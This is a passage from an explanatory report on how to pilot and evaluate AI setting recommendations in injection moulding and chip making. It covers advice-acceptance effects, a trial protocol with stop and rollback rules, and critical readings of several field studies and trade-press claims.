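Statistical software such as JMP can report both the within-group and the overall version of a capability index (*Statistical details for capability indices for normal distributions*), so a plant can easily compare one with the other by accident. The plant should settle on one formula, gauge and specification before the pilot begins. It also needs to measure other characteristics, because in the earlier case the Cpk for length rose from 1.00 to 1.25 while the parts became weaker.

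### Offering advice and following it

Suppose scrap is 4.0% in batches without advice and 3.4% in batches with it, and operators followed the advice in 60% of the batches that had it. Offering the advice then reduced scrap by 0.6 percentage points. If the offer changed nothing in the other 40%, the whole reduction came from the batches where operators followed the advice, and scrap in those batches fell by 0.6 points divided by 60%, or 1.0 percentage point.

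It may seem simpler to compare the batches where operators followed the advice with those where they refused it. This table shows why that fails:

| Operator's decision if offered advice | Share of batches | Scrap without the offer | Scrap with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it | 60% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Refuses it | 40% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| All batches | 100% | 4.0% | 3.4% |

Because the operators refused advice mostly on difficult batches, comparing 2.0% with 5.5% overstates the benefit. The difference is 3.5 points, more than three times the real benefit.

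The calculation of 1.0 point assumes that the advice affects the outcome only through the decision, which Wang and Baiocchi call full mediation. That would be false if a recommendation prompted operators to inspect the machine and they found a dirty sensor, even if they refused the recommended change. If such inspections accounted for 0.2 of the 0.6 points, following the advice would lower scrap by only about 0.7 points.

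Operators may also make the same change without advice. If they did so in 20% of the batches where none was offered, the offer changed the decision in only 40% of batches, and the effect in those batches would be 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5 points.

For a plant that will stay in advisory mode, the effect of offering advice matters more. A fall of 0.6 points saves $12,000 a year, less than the system costs, even though the advice works well when operators follow it. The plant could look into why operators reject the other recommendations. A closed loop might not save the full $20,000, because the 1.0-point fall applies only to changes that operators were willing to make.

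Refusals also increase the number of batches a trial needs. Detecting a fall of 0.6 points would take 387 batches per arm, compared with 132 for a fall of 1.0 points.

### Limits, early stopping and rollback

Besides rework, the secondary measures should include cycle time, breaking force and the time operators spend on the advice. Cycle time matters because scrap can also fall when the machine runs more slowly. Inspectors shouldn't know which batches were made with the advice, since they might judge those batches more leniently.

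The plant also has to decide in advance when to stop the pilot. If managers check the results five times and stop as soon as the difference passes the usual 5% test, the chance of declaring a useless system successful rises to about 14%. A simple solution is to let them stop early for harm but not for success.

Limits for harm should depend on the consequences. One part that breaks below 50 newtons is a good reason to stop at once, because a customer could receive others like it. Scrap varies too much for such a strict rule. If the plant counts 160 parts from each batch and pauses whenever it scraps more than 24 of them, normal variation will cause about one or two pauses in 280 batches.

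The rollback plan has to cover the software, the old settings and the suspect parts. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a system that keeps a conventional controller as a fallback after a new model goes live. In advisory mode, the equivalent is a printed sheet of standard settings beside the machine. The plant should practise the rollback once before the pilot starts, preferably on a night shift.

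### A one-page protocol for the moulded part

Coleman and Montgomery provide a 13-item planning sheet that covers the objective, the measures, the conditions to hold constant, the restrictions on the trial and the person who coordinates it. They recommend that engineers, operators and managers fill it in together. An objective should be specific and measurable, and the result should be able to change what the plant does. The protocol below follows this approach.

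The plant runs 15 shifts a week, and a batch of 200 parts takes 100 minutes. Each batch starts at the standard settings, and the first 40 parts don't count because the machine is still settling from the previous batch. This leaves 160 parts per batch, so each arm needs 139 batches, rounded up to 140 in the protocol.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Does offering the system's advice lower scrap by enough to cover its cost of $20,000 a year? |
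| Place and time | One moulding line, four weeks, 280 batches |
| Comparison | Advice shown, or system in shadow mode while operators work as usual |
| Assignment | In each pair of consecutive batches, a computer chooses at random which one gets the advice |
| Start of a batch | Restore 420 bar and the other standard settings; show any advice after part 40 |
| Main measure | Share of parts 41 to 200 that the plant scraps for any reason |
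| Capability | Cpk of length from one randomly chosen part per batch, using overall spread and the same gauge |
| Other measures | Rework, cycle time, breaking force, advice followed, reasons for refusal, unprompted changes |
| Held constant | Original resin, mould, specification, inspection method, model version |
| Allowed changes | Holding pressure from 380 to 440 bar; nothing irreversible |
| Strength check | Each shift, test a part made at the lowest pressure used; ship nothing from that shift until it passes |
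| Stop | Any part breaks below 50 newtons, or anyone reports a safety problem |
| Pause | More than 24 of the 160 counted parts in a batch are scrap |
| Rollback | Operator restores 420 bar; data team returns the system to shadow mode; quality manager holds parts made since the last good test |
| Analysis | Compare batches by whether the system offered advice, allowing for the pairs; no test for success before the end |
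| Decision | Wider use if the 95% interval for the fall in scrap lies above zero; shadow mode if it lies below one point; otherwise plan a second pilot |
| Coordinator | Process engineer, with a named deputy on each shift |

Measuring one part per batch gives 140 lengths in each arm. If Cpk rose from 1.00 to 1.25, the 95% interval for the improvement would be about 0.05 to 0.45.

A good result would apply only to this line, this resin and these four weeks. Hu and Wager make the same point about switchback trials, noting that a test in December doesn't establish the effect in July. The plant can keep checking during wider use by leaving a random tenth of its batches without advice. Over a year, this would measure the benefit to within about 0.3 points. If the advice saves one point, going without it on those batches would cost the plant about $2,000.

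## What field trials have found

Engineers at Hitachi ABB acted on a model's recommendations and measured the results, providing good evidence that such recommendations can improve factory output. Several injection-moulding studies are weaker evidence for this, although they report improvements that look similar or larger. In one of them the plant used no AI recommendations, and in others nobody changed a setting on the production line.

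### How Hitachi ABB chose what to change

Hitachi ABB's plant in Lenzburg, Switzerland, makes transistor chips in 200 processes. It tests every finished chip and scraps those that fail. The yield is the share that pass. Senoner and colleagues had records of 1,197 production batches, about 1.8 million chips, with 3,614 parameters for each batch. They trained a model on 957 of these to predict yield. To keep the real figures confidential, the company rescaled the yields so that the worst batch scored 0 and the best 100. The average was 82.1.

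They then used SHAP to divide each prediction among the parameters, and scored each process by

importance = Σⱼ (1/M) Σᵢ |φᵢⱼ|

where φᵢⱼ is the SHAP value of parameter j for batch i, M is the number of batches, and j runs over the parameters of that process. A process scores highly if its parameters often move the prediction a long way in either direction. An implantation process, which adds impurities to the silicon to change how it conducts, came first with 4.18. An etching process, which removes material, came second with 2.30. For 159 of the 200 processes, the score was below 0.1.

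The company agreed to test only two changes, because the plant was busy and the chips were expensive to make. But the parameters that the model had singled out in these two processes were all measurements, so engineers couldn't set them. The engineers suggested that the measurements might depend on which machine did the work. They could act on that possibility, because the plant had three machines for implantation and four for etching.

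Senoner and colleagues averaged each process's total SHAP value over the batches that had gone through each machine. The averages ranged from −13.40 for the worst machine to +2.40 for the best in implantation, and from −13.48 to +1.57 in etching. The recommendation was to use the best machine at both steps, and the company confirmed that this would not create a bottleneck.

### The experiment with 24 wafers

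The company tested each of the four combinations of best and worst machines on six wafers (372 chips). The table gives the rescaled yields.

| | Worst etching machine | Best etching machine |
|---|---|---|
| Worst implantation machine | 38.2 | 85.7 |
| Best implantation machine | 50.6 | 86.0 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from changing the etching machine. Changing the implantation machine added 12.4 points when the wafers went through the worst etching machine, but only 0.3 points when they went through the best one. Yet the model had ranked implantation higher. If the company had made only one change and had followed the ranking, these wafers would have reached 50.6 instead of 85.7.

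Senoner and colleagues explain that the importance score reflects both how often a problem occurred and how serious it was, and the worse implantation machines had handled more batches. Such a score is sensible for finding the largest total loss, but it doesn't explain why the model was also wrong about the benefit per batch. The machine averages imply a gain of 15.8 points from changing the implantation machine and 15.1 from changing the etching machine, but the gains in the experiment were 12.4 and 47.5 points, respectively.

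They also point out that a damaged chip can't be restored, so the two benefits need not add up. This is true, but it should have made the implantation change more valuable after the etching change. Suppose particles from implantation ruin 20% of chips and scratches from etching independently ruin 40%. While the scratching continues, removing the particles saves only 12% of the chips, because scratches ruin the other 8% anyway. Once the scratching stops, removing the particles saves the full 20%. The experiment found the opposite. The particles may do harm mainly in combination with the etching fault, or the 12.4 points may have been partly chance.

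Six wafers per group are too few to tell whether small differences between the groups are real. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for the four groups and don't explain how they divided the wafers. If wafers vary as much as whole batches do, with a standard deviation of 12.3 points, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 14 points between two groups of six, but it could not plausibly produce one of 47.5 points.

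The etching result also has a physical explanation. When the company's experts discussed the results, they said that the loading mechanism on one type of etching machine scratched wafers in four places. A plant can check an explanation like this by looking at where on the wafer the chips failed. Repairing the mechanism would be a more lasting solution than sending the wafers elsewhere. Hitachi ABB could instead use the worst machines for other processes, where the model had found no effect on yield.

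All 24 wafers came from one batch, so differences between batches could not distort the comparison, but the experiment also can't show how much the benefit would vary from one batch to the next.

### What the 21.7% and the 51.3% are measured against

Senoner and colleagues report that the two changes together cut yield loss, the share of chips that fail, by 21.7%. The company calculated this from the real yields by comparing the six wafers that received both changes with the average of past batches. The rescaled yields give almost the same result, 21.8%, since a rise in yield from 82.1 to 86.0 reduces the loss from 17.9 to 14.0.

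The cut would be 77% on the same scale if measured against the control group, but the control wafers did much worse than normal production. Their yield was 38.2, while only about 10% of past batches had yields below 65.

The comparison with past batches is fairer, but it measures six wafers against an average. About half of the past batches had yields above 85.5, so 86.0 was an ordinary result. Most of the benefit probably comes from avoiding very bad batches rather than improving typical ones. To measure this benefit, the company would have had to use the new routing for many batches and the old routing for others over the same period.

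The 51.3% cut in yield loss came later, on a different product with a low yield, after engineers changed two etching processes. The cut is relative to the previous five months, and there was no control group, so regression to the mean could explain part of it.

The rollout is still useful evidence that the model can find problems people have missed. Hitachi ABB's usual methods, correlation analysis and expert knowledge, had not identified either process. Senoner and colleagues also tried lasso, a form of regression that drops parameters with little predictive value. It dropped every parameter, even with terms for curves and interactions.

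The first study's choice of machines also held up when a random forest, another method based on decision trees, replaced the original model. The two rankings of processes had a correlation of 0.93, but both used SHAP, so this doesn't test the explanation method. *Explainable AI for Correct Root Cause Analysis of Product Quality* (2025) compared explanation methods on data from a planned moulding experiment and found that they gave different accounts of how the machine settings affected quality. A plant can therefore use such a ranking to decide what to test first, but it needs the test to find out which change works.

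### A plant that cut scrap without AI recommendations

*A Hybrid IoT-MES Data Architecture with REACT-5 Framework* (Hdid, Jebari and Samadi, 2026) reports that the scrap rate at a car-parts moulding plant fell from 2.57% to 1.41% after people changed how they recorded problems and passed them on. No AI model was used. Hdid and colleagues designed a system for training models on the plant's data but did not switch it on during the study.

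The procedure is called REACT-5, which stands for record, escalate, analyse, correct and track. The 5 refers to five kinds of cause: people, material, mould, machine and method. The worker who sets up the machine opens a ticket when something goes wrong and works through a checklist of these causes. If that doesn't solve the problem, the ticket goes to a maintenance technician and then to a process engineer, who each complete the checklist too. Software links every ticket to the production order and the machine cycle.

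After the change, the share of stoppage and quality-problem records with complete information on the cause rose from 32% to 85%. Two engineers who independently classified a sample of tickets agreed more than 90% of the time. The average time between unplanned failures rose from 18.4 to 22.9 hours.

The study compares scrap rates on 75 machines from January to July 2024 with those from September 2024 to October 2025. Averaged by machine, the scrap rate fell by 1.26 percentage points (95% interval 1.00 to 1.52). This interval treats the machines as independent, but a better resin supplier or a new plant manager could have affected all of them at once. The seasons also differ, since only the second period includes autumn, and it includes most of two. Staff were preparing for REACT-5 from May to July 2024, so any early benefit would have lowered the scrap rate in the first period and made the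 improvement look smaller.

Hdid and colleagues had no control group because the whole plant adopted the procedure together. They searched the plant's logs and found no maintenance campaign, material change or other improvement project at the same time. Scrap also fell on both small and large machines, on day and night shifts, and for both types of product. The log search is the more useful check, because another plant-wide cause could also have reduced scrap in every group.

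If most of this improvement came from REACT-5, better records and faster escalation can be worth as much as an AI system. The plant in the pilot example needed scrap to fall by one percentage point to cover the cost of its system, and here it fell by 1.16 points without AI. A plant that introduces AI recommendations, alerts and checklists together could easily credit the model with an improvement that came from the checklists. To avoid this, it can introduce the checklists everywhere first, then test whether the recommendations add anything. The completed tickets would also provide better data for training the model.

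### Recycled polypropylene in the laboratory

Recycled plastic varies more than new plastic, so settings that suit one delivery may not suit the next. In *Machine Learning-Based Process Control for Injection Molding of Recycled Polypropylene*, Krantz, Licata and colleagues (2025) call their approach to this problem closed-loop control, but their learned models did not control the laboratory machine. The models ran separately, while a commercial controller adjusted the machine's pressure during each cycle.

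Krantz and colleagues moulded 100 parts from five blends that ranged from runny to thick when melted. They trained three kinds of model on 80 parts from four of the blends and kept the 20 parts from the fifth for testing. The models predicted properties such as yield stress, the stress at which the plastic starts to deform permanently. They then searched 638 combinations of pressure and "trigger time" (the time the melted plastic takes to reach a certain point in the mould) for the one whose predicted result was closest to a target.

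When they used this search to recover the settings that had produced the test parts, the answers were wrong by between 3% and 25%, depending on the model and the property. They then moulded new parts at four of the suggested combinations:

| Original settings | Suggested settings | Original yield stress (MPa) | New yield stress (MPa) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 483 bar, 2 s | 512 bar, 2.5 s | 20.22 | 19.06 | −5.7% |
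| 457 bar, 3 s | 522 bar, 2.6 s | 19.90 | 18.79 | −5.6% |
| 483 bar, 2 s | 455 bar, 2.46 s | 20.22 | 19.02 | −5.9% |
| 457 bar, 3 s | 468 bar, 2.55 s | 19.90 | 19.79 | −0.6% |

Krantz and colleagues take these results as a sign that the models can suggest suitable settings and that the material can reach similar strength in different ways. The second point weakens the evidence for the first. In the training data, yield stress ranged from about 12 to 33 MPa across blends, but changing the trigger time from 2 to 3 seconds, with the accompanying change in pressure, altered it by less than 4% within any one blend. Randomly chosen settings might therefore have produced parts just as close to the target, and the study didn't include any for comparison.

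All four results were below the original strength. A 6% loss may not matter for a part with a wide safety margin, but it could make a part fail if it was already near the minimum strength. The study did not measure scrap rates or involve production operators, so it is better evidence of how hard it is to choose settings than of what a factory would gain.

### Defect predictions that changed no settings

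*Towards Cost-Optimal Zero-Defect Manufacturing in Injection Molding* (Greif, Ortner and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that cuts the cost of failures by more than 75%. The team, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, used past data on 5,912 parts, 197 of them defective, from a production line that moulds carbon-fibre-reinforced shells for cars. Their models predict which parts are defective, and nobody changed the process in response to the predictions.

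The saving comes from lowering the score at which the system flags a part, from the usual 0.5 to 0.02. Greif and colleagues assumed that a missed defect costs €100 and a false alarm €0.50, which makes it worthwhile to flag parts even when a defect is unlikely. They also added artificial examples of defects to the training data.

In a test on 1,183 parts, 39 of them defective, the best version missed about two defects on average and raised 86 false alarms. A version without the artificial examples missed about three and raised 24 false alarms. Under the test's cost assumptions, the best version was about 30% cheaper than the one without artificial examples. The most expensive of the four versions compared cost only about twice as much as the best, so these figures don't explain a 75% saving.

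The line makes a part about every 20 seconds, so an inspector using the best version would receive about 19 alarms an hour, 13 of them false. A cost of €0.50 for each false alarm is realistic only if rechecking a part takes very little time. The system could stop more bad parts from reaching customers, but it would not reduce the number that the line makes.

To reduce that number, the plant would need to know which setting to change. Greif and colleagues used SHAP for this and found that high motor power was the strongest sign of a defect. But the plant measures motor power rather than setting it, and it may rise because the melted plastic is too thick, in which case limiting the power would not help. For heating power, one of their best models associated high values with good parts and another associated them with defects, so an engineer could get opposite advice from the same data.

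In the study's most practical result, one type of model needed about 200 parts from a second dataset to give stable predictions if it had already learned from the first, compared with more than 450 if it was trained from scratch. This could shorten the time a system spends in shadow mode on a new machine. Greif and colleagues also cite earlier systems that did adjust moulding machines automatically, including one that significantly reduced variation in part weight.

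### How an estimate becomes a trial result

Results like these can be overstated when others cite them. Hong and colleagues calculated the 0.13% defect rate for windscreen trim by selecting past parts that already fell inside the recommended ranges. But Hdid and colleagues cite it as a reduction in defects, and *AI Control for Recycled PP Cuts Injection Defects*, a February 2026 trade article in Plastics Engineering, attributes it to "trials".

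The same article says the recycled-polypropylene model adjusts the pressure immediately to suit each batch, and that the neural network was the most accurate of the three models. But Krantz and colleagues found that the neural network did worse than the simpler models on every property except stiffness.

Plastics Engineering also reports that another AI method cut defects by 84.7% on a mould that makes several parts at once. The article doesn't say how many parts the test covered, how long it lasted or whether anything else changed. A plant should ask a supplier for these details, and how many recommendations people carried out, before relying on a percentage.

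### The studies compared

| Study | Design | Comparison | Outcome | Human role | Acceptance rate recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues, experiment | One batch in four groups of six wafers | Worst machines; past average | Yield 86.0 against 38.2; yield loss 21.7% below past average | Engineers proposed machine changes and the company tested them | No |
| Senoner and colleagues, rollout | Before and after, one product | Previous five months | Yield loss down 51.3% | Engineers chose and made the changes | No |
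| Hdid and colleagues | Before and after, 75 machines | Previous seven months | Scrap down from 2.57% to 1.41% | Staff diagnosed and corrected problems | No AI recommendations |
| Krantz and colleagues | Four laboratory runs | Parts made at the original settings | Yield stress 0.6% to 5.9% lower | Researchers ran the tests | No |
| Greif and colleagues | Past data | Other versions of the model | Calculated cost about 30% lower than without artificial examples | Nobody acted on the predictions | No |
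| Hong and colleagues | Past data | All parts in the test data | 0.13% defective inside the ranges, 1.00% overall | Experts selected the settings to study | No |

None of these studies measured how often operators accept recommendations. Engineers at Hitachi ABB strongly influenced the result by working out, before the trial, what the plant could change. The experiment then assigned the wafers to machines, so no operator had to decide during a shift whether to trust the model.

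The experiment therefore tested the changes themselves. In a moulding plant in advisory mode, results would also depend on operators accepting the right recommendations, one at a time and under time pressure. Even for the rollout, Senoner and colleagues don't report what share of the later wafers were made according to the new instructions. If some were not, the 51.3% would reflect both how well the changes worked and how consistently the plant carried them out.
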